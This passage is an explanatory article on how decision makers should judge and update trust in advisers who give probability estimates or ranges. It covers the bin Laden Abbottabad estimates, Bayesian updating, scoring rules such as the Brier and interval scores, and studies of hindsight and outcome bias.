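# How decision makers judge advisers who give probability ranges after surprises

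## What a probability range says and what counts as a surprise

Governments, courts and companies often have to make decisions that depend on future events or on facts nobody can check in time. These decision makers rely on estimates from advisers, who can be people or organisations, such as intelligence analysts, climate scientists, economists and forecasters of artificial intelligence. An adviser can give a single number, such as a 20% chance of war (a point estimate), or a range for that chance, such as 10% to 30% (a probability range). When something happens that the estimate made look improbable, the decision maker has to decide how much to blame the adviser and whether to believe the adviser next time. Psychologists have studied how people make that judgement. Whether it is fair depends on what the estimate meant, which is not as obvious as it seems.

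### The Abbottabad estimates

In the spring of 2011 the CIA thought it might have found Osama bin Laden in a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, and President Barack Obama asked his advisers for the chances that he lived there. *War and Chance* (Friedman, 2019) reports that the head of the CIA's bin Laden unit answered 95%. Michael Morell, the agency's deputy director, thought about 60%, and other views clustered around 70% or 80%. "Red Teams", analysts told to argue the sceptical case, gave estimates as low as 30% or 40%. Robert Gates, then Secretary of Defense, remembered a narrower range in the Miller Center's *Presidential Oral Histories*, from 40% to 80%, and recalled that Obama called it "a 50/50 crapshoot". After the raid that killed bin Laden, Obama told CBS that it had been "a 55/45 situation", as The Washington Times reported.

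Obama complained that the discussion had produced "not more certainty but more confusion", and later said that the probabilities had "disguised uncertainty". James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, thought the "percentages of confidence" meant little because it was all subjective judgement.

Clapper's phrase mixes three things that are worth separating: a chance, a range around that chance, and confidence in the evidence. Morell's 60% was a chance, his estimate of how likely it was that bin Laden was in the compound. Leon Panetta, the CIA's director, gave a range of 60% to 80%, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Osama bin Laden's Death One Month Later*. The famous spread from 30% to 95% combines the point estimates of people who disagreed. It is not a probability range in the same sense, because nobody in the room is on record as holding it. On confidence in the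 evidence, Perry's *Lessons from the Osama bin Laden raid* quotes Admiral Mike Mullen, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, as noting that there was "no smoking gun". It also quotes the homeland security adviser John Brennan as "very confident" that the man in the compound was bin Laden. The two statements are compatible, because Mullen was describing the evidence and Brennan was giving a chance in words.

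The last of these is called analytic confidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, define it as the degree to which analysts believe they have a sound basis for assessing uncertainty. Confidence and the estimated chance can vary independently. Someone who has studied an election rigorously and someone who has never looked at the race may both put a candidate's chance at 50%, but with different levels of confidence. The odds of drawing a black card, a diamond or an ace from a shuffled deck all differ, but the grounds for each estimate are equally good.

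Friedman and Zeckhauser split analytic confidence into three parts: how reliable the available evidence is, how wide the range of reasonable opinion is, and how far new information might move the estimate. They illustrate the importance of reliable evidence with a case from 2007. Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, told President George W. Bush that a reactor at al-Kibar in Syria was of course part of a weapons programme, but that he could report this only with low confidence because his analysts could not find the programme's other parts. Although the probability was close to certainty, the weakness of the evidence counted against a strike, and Bush decided not to order one.

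Friedman and Zeckhauser also tested whether officials respond to these distinctions when someone spells them out. They gave 223 national security professionals at the US National War College short scenarios and randomly varied each part of confidence. One scenario described a hostage rescue with either a 60% or a 75% chance that the hostages were in the target compound. Each part of confidence had its own effect on how the officials evaluated the decision. As Friedman and Zeckhauser concede, a survey cannot reproduce the pressure of the Situation Room, but the result is evidence against the idea that the distinctions are too fine for practical people.

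Intelligence agencies have built similar distinctions into their rules. British analysts use one framework for likelihood, the Probability Yardstick, and another for confidence, according to *Explaining uncertainty in UK intelligence assessment* (2025). In the United States, *ICD 203*, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, ties each likelihood word to a range of percentages, such as 55% to 80% for "likely" and 20% to 45% for "unlikely". Still, researchers at the National Intelligence University report that questions from senior officials revealed confusion when an assessment put likelihood and confidence in the same sentence.

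### Why a range implies a point

An adviser may give a probability of "between 40% and 80%" and decline to narrow it. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014) argue in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* that, for a decision maker choosing between courses of action, such a range is no different from a single number.

A probability can express a degree of belief. Suppose someone can choose between two bets with the same prize. One wins if a foreign leader falls by the end of the year, and the other wins if a marble drawn blind from an urn with 30 red and 70 black marbles is red. A person who prefers the urn thinks the leader's fall is at most 30% likely. If we adjust the mix of marbles until the person has no preference between the bets, the share of red marbles is that person's probability that the leader will fall, even if that person has little evidence for it.

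If nobody can tell which of two urns has 40% red marbles and which has 80%, the chance of drawing red from either one is ½ × 40% + ½ × 80% = 60%. Acting as if the chance were lower treats the 40% urn as more likely, which contradicts the assumption that the two are equally plausible. If 80% is twice as plausible as 40%, the chance is ⅔ × 80% + ⅓ × 40%, or about 67%. Either way, an adviser who gives a range implies a single number, even if they refuse to state it.

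The same arithmetic applies to a group. Averaging four of the Abbottabad figures (40%, 60%, 80% and 95%) gives 69%, well above Obama's 50/50. Friedman and Zeckhauser suspect that he gave the low estimates too much weight, even though the Red Team's figure should have counted for less because the team had orders to be sceptical. They also think it is a common mistake to lower a probability out of caution. Fear of a failed raid is a reason to require a higher probability before ordering one, but it doesn't change how likely it is that bin Laden is in the house.

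Except in cases of complete ignorance, the argument depends heavily on its assumptions. Somebody has to supply the weights, and the midpoint is right only if no part of the range is more plausible than another. Averaging across advisers also requires that they have seen the same evidence. For example, two analysts might both start at a 5% chance of war. One learns of secret arms imports and moves to 30%, while the other learns of unannounced air force exercises and moves to 40%. The combined figure should probably be above 40%, because each analyst is missing a reason for alarm that the other has.

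Many people also resist the conclusion itself. They would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black marbles than on one with an unknown mix, a preference that economists call ambiguity aversion. Friedman and Zeckhauser, like most decision theorists, regard this preference as a fallacy. The argument, which goes back to the economist Daniel Ellsberg, is that the same people prefer the known urn whether the winning color is red or black. If those choices reflected their beliefs, they would have to think that red and black are each less than 50% likely in the unknown urn, which is impossible. But the al-Kibar case suggests that this argument has a limit, because a president who must justify a strike in public can have good political and ethical reasons to ask for more than a high expected probability.

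The more practical reply is that a decision maker can often wait for more information, and a bare point estimate doesn't show how much that information might change the estimate. Friedman and Zeckhauser accept this and call the missing attribute responsiveness. They imagine three briefings Obama might have received in April 2011, all starting from a 70% chance that bin Laden was in Abbottabad.

| Prospects for new evidence | What analysts may believe a month later | Average |
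|---|---|---|
| No new sources | 60%, 70% or 80%, each equally likely | 70% |
| Small shifts | 0% (a 5% chance), 50% (a 20% chance) or 80% (a 75% chance) | 70% |
| Possible proof | 0% (a 15% chance), 100% (a 35% chance) or 70% (a 50% chance) | 70% |

The average has to stay at 70%, because analysts who expect their estimate to rise should raise it now. But the briefings support different actions. Waiting has little benefit if no new sources are expected, while the chance of proof within a month may well justify a delay.

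A range does not necessarily supply what a point estimate leaves out. A range of 60% to 80% could mean that next week's evidence will move the estimate, or that the experts disagree and will keep disagreeing whatever they learn. By the spring of 2011, the Abbottabad estimates were far apart, but the CIA had nearly run out of ways to learn more. Because a range can be ambiguous in this way, Friedman and Zeckhauser want advisers to give one number for the chance and explain separately how far it might move.

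Combining the estimates into a single figure of 69% would have hidden the disagreement between the advisers, which was arguably informative too. When Obama asked Morell why his figure was so much lower than the unit chief's, Morell answered that the counterterrorism officers trusted their methods after recent successes, whereas his own work on Iraq's supposed weapons had made him wary of circumstantial evidence. By Morell's account, this exchange did much to frame the decision.

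### Intervals for dates and quantities

Everything so far concerns the chance of one event. Advisers also give ranges for dates and amounts, and these describe possible outcomes rather than probabilities. Teigen (2022), in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, gives the example of a highway project that planners expect to take two to five years and to cost between 90 and 180 million dollars. Such a range is a prediction interval if it comes with a stated chance that the true value will fall within it. It should not be reduced to its midpoint. Friedman and Zeckhauser limit their argument to probabilities, and say that condensing a range of possible outcomes, such as the number of nuclear weapons another state might hold, would be inappropriate.

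The difference between a range for a quantity and a range for a probability matters most once the outcome is known. If the highway takes seven years, the outcome is clearly outside the range of two to five. But suppose an adviser gave a coup a 10% to 30% chance. The coup either happens or does not, and neither outcome can fall inside or outside that range. If the estimate is right, a coup should happen in about one to three of every ten such cases. A single event can refute only an estimate of exactly 0% or 100%. For estimates in between, one needs many of them to check their calibration (the match between stated chances and how often such events happen) or to grade them with a scoring rule.

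A value outside the interval contradicts the adviser less than it seems to, because an adviser who gave the interval an 80% chance of containing the value was also saying that about one in five such intervals would miss. The width of an interval depends on the stated chance, so the same adviser could honestly offer a narrow interval at 60% or one perhaps twice as wide at 90%.

People tend to ignore the probability attached to an interval. In experiments that Teigen reviews, participants judged values inside an interval or exactly on its edge as correctly predicted, and their ratings dropped sharply for values just outside it. This happened whatever probability the interval carried. People who produce intervals can ignore the probability too. Software developers estimating how long their tasks would take gave equally wide intervals whether researchers had asked for 90%, 75% or 50% certainty.

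### Four kinds of surprise

A surprise, for the purpose of judging advisers, is an outcome that the estimate called unlikely or a value outside the stated interval. Decision makers also complain of surprise when a warning comes to nothing, which makes four cases:

- An unlikely event happens. An adviser gives a coup a 5% chance, and the army seizes power.
- A likely event does not happen. Had the Abbottabad compound turned out to hold a drug dealer, the unit chief's 95% would belong here.
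- A value falls outside a prediction interval, like the highway that takes seven years.
- Nothing follows a warning. This is a false alarm.

How surprising an outcome is depends on the probability the forecaster gave it. The Red Team put the chance that bin Laden was in the compound at 40%, which counts as "unlikely" on the American scale. He was there, but events with a 40% chance happen two times in five. His presence would have been far more awkward for a forecaster who had said 5%. When a forecaster uses a vague phrase, it may be impossible to tell whether the outcome was a surprise at all, as when the Joint Chiefs gave the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba a "fair chance" of success.

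Strictly speaking, a false alarm is a surprise only if the warning gave the event a high probability. If an adviser warns of a 10% chance of an attack and no attack comes, the more likely outcome has happened. The people who paid for precautions may still feel misled, even though the precautions may be why no attack came.

Officials often use the word "surprise" more broadly. In his interview for the Miller Center's *Presidential Oral Histories*, Panetta described being surprised as a CIA director's greatest fear, and said the agency had not grasped the potential for the Arab Spring. His complaint is about a missing estimate, so asking whether a number was too high or too low cannot settle it.

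### Credibility and blame

A surprise can lower an adviser's credibility, which is how expert and trustworthy people think the adviser is. It can also bring blame, which is how far people hold the adviser responsible for a bad outcome.

Researchers typically measure credibility by having participants rate how knowledgeable, competent or honest an adviser seems, or how willing they would be to rely on the adviser again. To measure blame, they ask how responsible the adviser is for what went wrong, or how much criticism or punishment the adviser deserves. The exact wording can change the result. In an early study, Teigen found that people picked a precise estimate over a vaguer one both when asked which was more believable and when asked which they would be more sceptical about.

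Credibility and blame are worth asking about separately. Panetta said his constant fear in government was taking the blame for a mistake made by someone he had never met. Such blame need not have made anyone think him a worse judge of evidence. Credibility and blame can also rise together. Fox and Irwin suggested that a speaker who says "I am 70% sure" seems to take more responsibility than one who says "there is a 70% chance", and so might earn more trust beforehand and more blame after an error. In a later study, however, people trusted a manager who said "it is very uncertain" more than one who said "I am very uncertain".

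Advisers may hope that a wide range will protect them on both counts. Friedman and Zeckhauser call this a semantic trick, since a decision maker who understands probability will judge the adviser by the single probability that the range implies. Their argument is about how such a decision maker should respond, and they did not test whether real decision makers respond that way.

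## How much one surprise should lower trust in an adviser

One surprise rarely shows whether an adviser judged badly or had bad luck. But a decision maker can work out how far trust should fall, given some assumptions about how often good and poor advisers are wrong.

### Updating on one event

Suppose a decision maker is 80% sure that an adviser is good. A good adviser is calibrated, so events they call 10% likely happen 10% of the time, while events that a poor adviser calls 10% likely happen 30% of the time. The adviser gives a coup a 10% chance, and the coup happens.

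In 1,000 cases like this one, 800 would involve a good adviser and 200 a poor one. A coup would follow in 80 of the good advisers' cases and 60 of the poor advisers' cases. Good advisers were involved in 80 of those 140 cases, so the decision maker's trust should fall from 80% to 80/140, or about 57%. Had there been no coup, trust would have risen to about 84%, because 720 of the 860 cases without a coup involve a good adviser.

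This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief from evidence. It is easier to use with odds. The decision maker starts at 4 to 1 in favour of a good adviser. The coup was a third as likely if the adviser was good as if the adviser was poor (10% against 30%), so the odds fall to 4 to 3. A year without a coup would multiply the odds by 90/70.

It takes between four and five uneventful forecasts to regain the trust lost after one surprise. A good adviser still gains trust over time, because there are on average nine uneventful forecasts for every surprise. A poor adviser has only seven for every three surprises and loses trust over time.

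How far trust should fall depends on how inaccurate a poor adviser's estimates are. If events that a poor adviser calls 10% likely happen only 15% of the time, the coup should lower trust to 73%. Trust can fall further after a bolder estimate. If the adviser had given the coup a 1% chance, and events that poor advisers call 1% likely happen 10% of the time, trust should fall to 29%. The result also depends on prior trust. With the original figures, a minister who was 95% sure of the adviser should still be 86% sure after the coup, while a minister who was 50% sure should drop to 25%. The two ministers can therefore reasonably disagree about the adviser afterwards.

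The calculation does not depend on how many people the coup killed. Lowering trust in the adviser further because of the death toll would be outcome bias, which means judging advice by its result when the result adds no information about the quality of the advice.

### How many forecasts it takes

Suppose the decision maker wants evidence that favours a good adviser over a poor one by 20 to 1. Each uneventful forecast multiplies the odds by 9/7 and each surprise divides them by 3. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so a good adviser gains on average

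0.9 × ln(9/7) + 0.1 × ln(1/3) ≈ 0.116

per forecast. The target is ln(20), or about 3.0, and 3.0 divided by 0.116 is about 26. It takes about 26 comparable forecasts on average. Over 26 such forecasts a good adviser has a 94% chance of at least one surprise, so a decision maker who dismisses advisers after their first surprise will lose nearly all the good ones before the evidence is in.

That figure assumes a large gap in quality. If events that the poor adviser calls 10% likely happen 15% of the time instead of 30%, the number rises to about 275. *The forecasting proficiency test*, written by a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, says it takes around 100 questions to tell consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones. *Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world* uses simulations, where the true probabilities are known, and notes that even a forecaster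 who always reports the true probability will sometimes look bad.

The forecasts also have to be separate pieces of evidence. If an adviser makes 26 forecasts about one war, a single wrong belief about one general could spoil most of them. Some fields also produce few outcomes to check. For this reason, Grimmer, Knox and Westwood argue that claims of skill at forecasting US presidential elections do not rest on reliable evaluation. A long record is useful where one exists, because there is growing evidence that forecasters with very accurate records tend to stay accurate (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021, *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*).

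### Looking only at disasters

People often examine forecasts only after something has gone wrong. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that this can make the best available forecaster look worse than a deliberately bad one.

Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a part that a forecaster could know in advance and a part that nobody could. The "perfect" forecaster knew the first part and based its predictions on it. The "extremist" had the same knowledge but added 2.5 to every prediction, a large exaggeration given that about two thirds of the outcomes lie between −1 and 1. Across all outcomes, the perfect forecaster's average error was 0.64 and the extremist's was 2.51. On only the largest 5% of outcomes, the perfect forecaster's average error was 1.35 and the extremist's was 1.16.

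An adviser who expects this kind of review has a reason to exaggerate. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) explains that nobody checks the forecast if the predicted disaster fails to arrive, but the forecaster gets the credit if it does. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, Denrell and Fang (2010) argue that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. Extreme outcomes are rare, so people who use all the available information seldom predict them. People who rely on intuition predict them more often, so they are overrepresented among those who get one right. Denrell and Fang derive this from a formal model and find consistent results in two laboratory experiments and in data on professional forecasts.

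Lerch and colleagues show that grouping cases by the adviser's forecast instead of by the outcome avoids the distortion. A minister reviewing the coup estimate should therefore collect all the events to which the adviser gave about a 10% chance and count how many occurred.

### Scoring a record

Calibration is not enough to make an adviser useful. If 2% of countries have a coup each year, an adviser who says 2% for every country every year will be well calibrated but will never help anyone decide which embassy to evacuate. Useful forecasts are also what statisticians call sharp, meaning that they give probabilities close to 0% or 100%. A scoring rule measures calibration and sharpness together.

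The Brier score is the most common rule for scoring the stated probability of an event. It is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) uses the example of a 60% forecast that Bashar al-Assad would lose the presidency of Syria by the end of 2018. The forecast scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 if he loses it by then and (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 if he doesn't.

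In the coup example, a forecast of 10% scores 0.81 if the coup happens and 0.01 if it does not. If it happens, the good and poor advisers both score 0.81. Over many such forecasts, the good adviser averages 0.09 and the poor one 0.25, the same as answering 50% to every question. Averages are comparable only if the advisers faced similar questions, since even a skilled forecaster can't average better than 0.25 on fair coin tosses over the long run.

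The Brier score squares the gap between forecast and outcome, which gives advisers a reason to report what they believe. Mitchell and Ferro, in *Proper Scoring Rules for Interval Probabilistic Forecasts*, compare this with using the plain gap. An adviser who believes that a coup is 10% likely expects a plain gap of 0.18 after saying 10%, but only 0.10 after saying 0%. With the Brier score, where lower is better, the adviser expects 0.09 after saying 10% and 0.10 after saying 0%. A rule is called proper if an adviser can never expect to do better by saying something other than what they believe, and strictly proper if every other answer is expected to do worse.

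For a date or an amount, the equivalent is the interval score:

score = width of the interval + (2/α) × distance of any miss

Here α is the probability the adviser gives to the outcome falling outside the interval. For an 80% interval, α is 0.2, so each year by which the outcome misses the interval adds a penalty of 10 points. Suppose two advisers each give an 80% interval for the year of an event, as forecasters of AI progress often do. One says 2027 to 2035 and the other says 2029 to 2031.

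| Event arrives in | Score for 2027 to 2035 | Score for 2029 to 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8 + 10 × 1 = 18 | 2 + 10 × 3 = 32 |
| 2030 | 8 | 2 |
| 2036 | 8 + 10 × 1 = 18 | 2 + 10 × 5 = 52 |

If the event happens in 2026, both advisers have missed, and someone who only counts misses would rate them equally. The interval score gives the second adviser the worse score, because that adviser missed by more and had claimed to know more. If the event happens in 2030, the second adviser rightly gets the better score.

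The multiplier of 10 gives the adviser a reason to be honest about the width. Moving the end of the interval from 2035 to 2036 always adds one point for width, but it saves about ten points if the event comes later than that. The extra year is therefore worth adding only while the chance of a later arrival is above one in ten. The same is true of the early end, so the adviser does best by leaving a 10% chance on each side, which gives an 80% interval. *Scoring Interval Forecasts* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2020) shows that for intervals with equal chances on each side, the interval score is the only suitable choice under fairly natural conditions.

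Bayes' rule applies to intervals too. Lee (2026), in *Confidence as Forecast*, argues for reading the stated level of a statistical confidence interval as a probability forecast that the interval contains the true value. Suppose a good adviser's 80% intervals miss one time in five, a poor adviser's miss half the time, and the decision maker is 80% sure that an adviser is good. After one miss, the decision maker should be only about 62% sure.

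### Why probability ranges are hard to score

An adviser who gives a coup a 10% to 30% chance is much harder to score, because neither a coup nor its absence would prove the range wrong.

The obvious ways to score a range all fail. Applying the Brier score to the midpoint ignores the range's width, so 10% to 30%, 0% to 40% and a plain 20% all get the same score. Using whichever end is closer to the outcome gives a perfect score to an adviser who always says 0% to 100%. If the score uses the end further from the outcome, widening a range can only hurt, so a sensible adviser stops giving ranges.

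Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011), in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, proved that no scoring rule that produces a single number can be strictly proper for forecasts that give a lower and an upper probability for an event, at least if small changes in the range make only small changes in the score. This means that such a rule cannot guarantee that an adviser who believes "10% to 30%" does best by saying exactly that. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, in *Scoring imprecise credences*, later generalised the theorem slightly.

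The theorem applies to advisers whose belief is itself a range. Some advisers have a single number in mind and give a range because their office requires one, as weather services often do for the chance of rain. Mitchell and Ferro show that proper scoring is possible for these advisers if the ranges come from a fixed menu that covers 0% to 100% without overlaps. Even then, applying the Brier score to the midpoint is proper only if all the ranges are equally wide. The ranges on the official American scale for intelligence estimates differ in width. "Unlikely" runs from 20% to 45%, with a midpoint of 32.5%, and "even chance" runs from 45% to 55%, with a midpoint of 50%. An analyst who believes 43% should say "unlikely", but would expect a better score for saying "even chance" because 43% is closer to 50% than to 32.5%. Mitchell and Ferro derive a corrected Brier score that removes this incentive.

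In *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) argue that advisers who cannot settle on one probability are hard to score because they cannot decide what to report. One report has the best expected score if the chance of a coup is 10% and another if it is 30%, so an adviser who believes only that the chance lies somewhere in between has no way to choose. They have the decision maker tell the adviser how the range will be turned into a decision, for example by averaging it or planning for the worst case. But an adviser who knows the exact method can tailor the report to it. If the decision maker always averages, "40% to 80%" and "60%" lead to the same decision. Singh and colleagues therefore propose that the decision maker reveal only the probability of using each method, and that the score depend on which method is drawn at random. Honest reporting is then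 the adviser's best policy.

Another approach is to ask the adviser to list, instead of one best answer, every single-number forecast that would be best under at least one probability they consider possible. *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, 2025) shows that an ordinary proper score can then recover the adviser's whole set of probabilities. The paper's results also imply that a cautious adviser who must give one number, and wants to minimize their worst expected Brier score, will report the point in their range closest to 50%. An adviser whose range is 10% to 30% will say 30%, and one whose range is 40% to 80% will say 50%.

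It is hard to imagine a cabinet office choosing among decision methods at random. It would be easier to ask the adviser for one number alongside the range and score that number, much as Friedman and Zeckhauser recommend for other reasons. The width of the range would then be unscored, and the decision maker would have to judge it by the adviser's reasons for it.

### What coarse estimates cost

If an adviser can be scored on a single number, a vaguer estimate may look safer. Many foreign policy analysts defend vagueness by arguing that world politics does not allow more precision. Friedman and colleagues tested that argument with 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project. Between 2011 and 2015, 1,832 volunteers gave percentage estimates for 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date.

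Friedman and colleagues calculated the Brier scores of the original forecasts. They then divided the scale from 0% to 100% into a few bins, moved every forecast to the midpoint of its bin and recalculated the scores. With three bins, every forecast above 67% became 83.3%. Each set of bins represented a way officials actually express uncertainty. Two bins match phrases such as "we assess", which convey only that something is probably true, and three match low, moderate and high confidence. The table gives the average percentage by which the Brier score got worse.

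| Forecasters | Official US scale (7 unequal bins) | 7 equal bins | 3 bins | 2 bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained individuals | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained groups | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters (top 2% each year) | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

Using the official seven-step scale reduced accuracy very little for most forecasters. Using only two or three bins reduced it much more, mainly among the most accurate forecasters. The superforecasters' percentage losses are so large partly because their error scores were already close to zero, so even a small absolute loss is a large proportion. A few outlying questions also raise the averages. The median loss for superforecasters was 55% with three bins and 142% with two.

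For forecasters as a whole, rounding the most extreme estimates (below 14% or above 86%) slightly improved the median score, which suggests that many people who said 2% would have done better to say 7%. Once Friedman and colleagues had allowed for forecasting skill, one hour of training in probability predicted who benefited from precision, but education and numeracy did not.

The forecasts looked ahead 76 days on average, so the study offers little guidance on questions that take years to resolve. Friedman and colleagues also rounded the forecasts into bins after they were made, and an adviser who chooses a range to fit the evidence may lose less information than one whose answer someone else has rounded. Still, the results are evidence against the view that a vague estimate loses no information because the precise one was guesswork.

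### What else may fairly count against an adviser

Since one outcome is weak evidence, a decision maker has good reason to look at how the adviser reached the estimate. Suppose 5% of good advisers and 50% of poor ones would overlook an available report of troop movements near the capital. By Bayes' rule, finding that the adviser overlooked it should lower trust from 80% to about 29%, a much larger fall than the coup itself justified. The finding would be equally strong evidence if no coup had happened.

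Failing to disclose an assumption can also be a serious fault. An adviser might put the chance of a coup at 5% on the assumption that the president stays in good health. Unless the adviser states that assumption, the minister won't know to ask again when the president goes into hospital, and will go on relying on a figure that no longer applies. The minister can fairly blame the adviser for that, even if the 5% was sound when given.

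A range can also be too wide to use, but how wide is too wide depends on the decision. A minister who would evacuate an embassy at any chance above 20% can act on "30% to 70%" but would find it harder to act on "10% to 30%", which is half as wide but includes the 20% threshold. An adviser does nothing wrong by giving a wide range if the evidence supports nothing narrower. It is fair to criticize an adviser who had grounds to narrow the range but left it wide to avoid being proved wrong.

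These checks also have limits. Grimmer and colleagues accept that relevant predictors and sound statistical methods can help eliminate implausible election forecasts, but argue that theory alone cannot rule out plausible ones. Two advisers may both have read everything, stated their assumptions and given usable ranges, and still disagree about the chance of a coup. Decision makers can then tell which adviser to trust more only from a longer record.

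## How knowing the outcome changes the judgement

Knowing that a coup happened can distort a minister's review of an adviser's 10% estimate in two ways. The minister may come to believe that the evidence had pointed to a much higher figure, which is hindsight bias. Or the minister may accept that 10% was the right figure and still think less of the adviser, which is outcome bias. A written record of what the adviser knew at the time should help reduce hindsight bias. It would probably do less to reduce outcome bias, which appears even when nobody disputes the probability.

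### Hindsight bias

In the 1970s, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff ran the best-known experiments on hindsight bias, with students in Israel as participants. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of his 1975 paper, students read a short account of an unfamiliar event that could have ended in four ways. One account described the 1814 war between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The Gurkhas were few but fought well in the mountains, where British commanders had little experience.

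One group of 20 students read only the account. Four other groups of 20 also read a final sentence that presented one of the four endings as true, so three of those groups were told a false ending. All the students then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the facts in the account.

| Ending | Average estimate without knowing the ending | Average estimate after reading that this ending happened |
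|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff used four events, two of them with two sets of students. In all 24 comparisons, students gave an outcome a higher probability if they believed it had happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Measured by the change in the odds, the effect was largest for outcomes that had looked unlikely, the ones that would count as surprises.

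The students also rated each fact's relevance on a seven-point scale. Students who thought the British had won gave an average rating of 5.78 to the fact that British officers had become cautious only after sharp defeats, while those who thought the Gurkhas had won gave it 4.11. Similarly, an ambiguous report may look like a clear warning to someone searching the files after a coup.

Some of this could be reasonable learning, since a reader who hears that the Gurkhas won has learned something about mountain warfare. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* (Kreis, Hermann and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier evidence that hindsight bias accompanies better estimates for new cases, which suggests that the bias is partly a by-product of learning. But learning cannot justify the results of two further experiments by Fischhoff. He asked one class to answer as they would have without knowing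 the ending, and their answers still shifted by an average of 9.2 points. He asked another class to guess the answers of students who had not known the ending, and their guesses shifted by 8.7 points. The second task resembles that of a minister judging what an adviser could have foreseen.

Knowing the outcome can also change how people remember a forecast. Before President Richard Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Mao Zedong. Up to six months later, when the same people believed an event had happened, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they had. A minister who misremembers an adviser's 10% as 25% could therefore be too lenient, while one who has the 10% in writing but now thinks the evidence had pointed to 25% could be too harsh.

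*Hindsight* (Fischhoff, 1974) applies these findings to a prison warden's decision. In 1974 the Oregon State Penitentiary gave Carl Bowles, a convicted murderer who had been a model prisoner, an overnight pass, and he fled. A local newspaper wrote that his record, "as we read it now", showed that he could not be trusted. Fischhoff points out that Bowles's good behaviour would have meant something quite different if he had come back. The escape alone did not show that the warden had decided badly.

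FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three attempts to repeat the 1975 work, with mixed results. Chen and colleagues succeeded in 2021 with 890 participants, finding that average answers differed by 0.6 standard deviations (d = 0.60). Pinto (2024) found no significant effect. *Hindsight Bias* (Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo, 2025) also reported no significant effect and concluded that the original experiment replicates poorly. Many experiments with other materials have found hindsight bias, so the failures are stronger evidence against this procedure than against the bias in general.

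The size and form of the bias also seem to depend on the question asked. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants who knew an outcome first gave it a probability of about 59%, then lowered this to about 49% when asked for a foresight estimate. That correction was as large as the usual bias. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants' memories of their expectations shifted towards the outcome, but they rated the outcome as less foreseeable than they had beforehand. Blame presumably depends more on whether an event seems foreseeable than on what people remember expecting, so a memory effect alone doesn't show that an adviser will be treated harshly.

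### Outcome bias

In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) tested whether outcomes affect people's judgements even when the probability is fixed. They gave 20 American undergraduates a series of medical cases. In one, a 55-year-old man has a painful heart condition. An operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead.

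The students rated the quality of the physician's thinking from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the risk was 8% in both versions. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes should affect such ratings. Seven said no but still gave higher ratings after successes.

A later experiment is closer to an adviser's situation. A patient who cannot decide asks the physician for advice, and the physician knows that the patient will follow it. Students predicted the physician's future competence on a scale from 0 to 100. Their ratings were about 3.4 points lower after bad outcomes, even though Baron and Hershey had excluded anyone who thought that outcomes should count. The effect is small, but it concerns trust in future advice as well as the quality of one decision.

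In some versions of that experiment, one hospital study put the risk of death at 4% and another put it at 12%. Students rated the physician as less competent in these versions than when the risk was a flat 8%, whether the patient lived or died. A bad outcome did not lower the ratings significantly more in these versions than in the flat 8% version.

Outcome bias has the better replication record. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 online participants and found effects of d = 0.77 to 1.1, compared with 0.21 to 0.53 in the original. The effects may be larger because each new participant saw only one ending, whereas the original students rated both, and many remembered their first answer and repeated it. Among participants who said outcomes should not count, the effect was still 0.64, with a wide margin of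 error (0.21 to 1.08).

Baron and Hershey suggest several causes of this effect. One is that a death draws attention to the arguments against operating. Some of their tests support this, but it explains only part of the effect. Some students also seemed to treat luck as a personal trait, and one wrote that a good outcome showed that the physician "has good luck with his decisions". People may also apply a useful rule, that bad results often come from bad decisions, to cases where it doesn't hold.

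### Blame for terrorist attacks

In May 2002 Condoleezza Rice, then the US national security adviser, said of the September 11 attacks, "I don't think anybody could have predicted" that hijackers would use an airliner as a missile. Officials who offer this defence hope people will blame them less for failing to stop an attack if it was improbable. McGraw, Todorov and Kunreuther (2011), in *A policy maker's dilemma*, tested whether people blame them less.

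Sixty students were first asked how the Department of Homeland Security should set its budget. Of these, 55% wanted it to balance the likelihood of attacks against their consequences, and only 1% wanted it to focus on the attacks that would bring it the most blame. When another 38 students had to choose between likelihood and severity, 68% chose likelihood.

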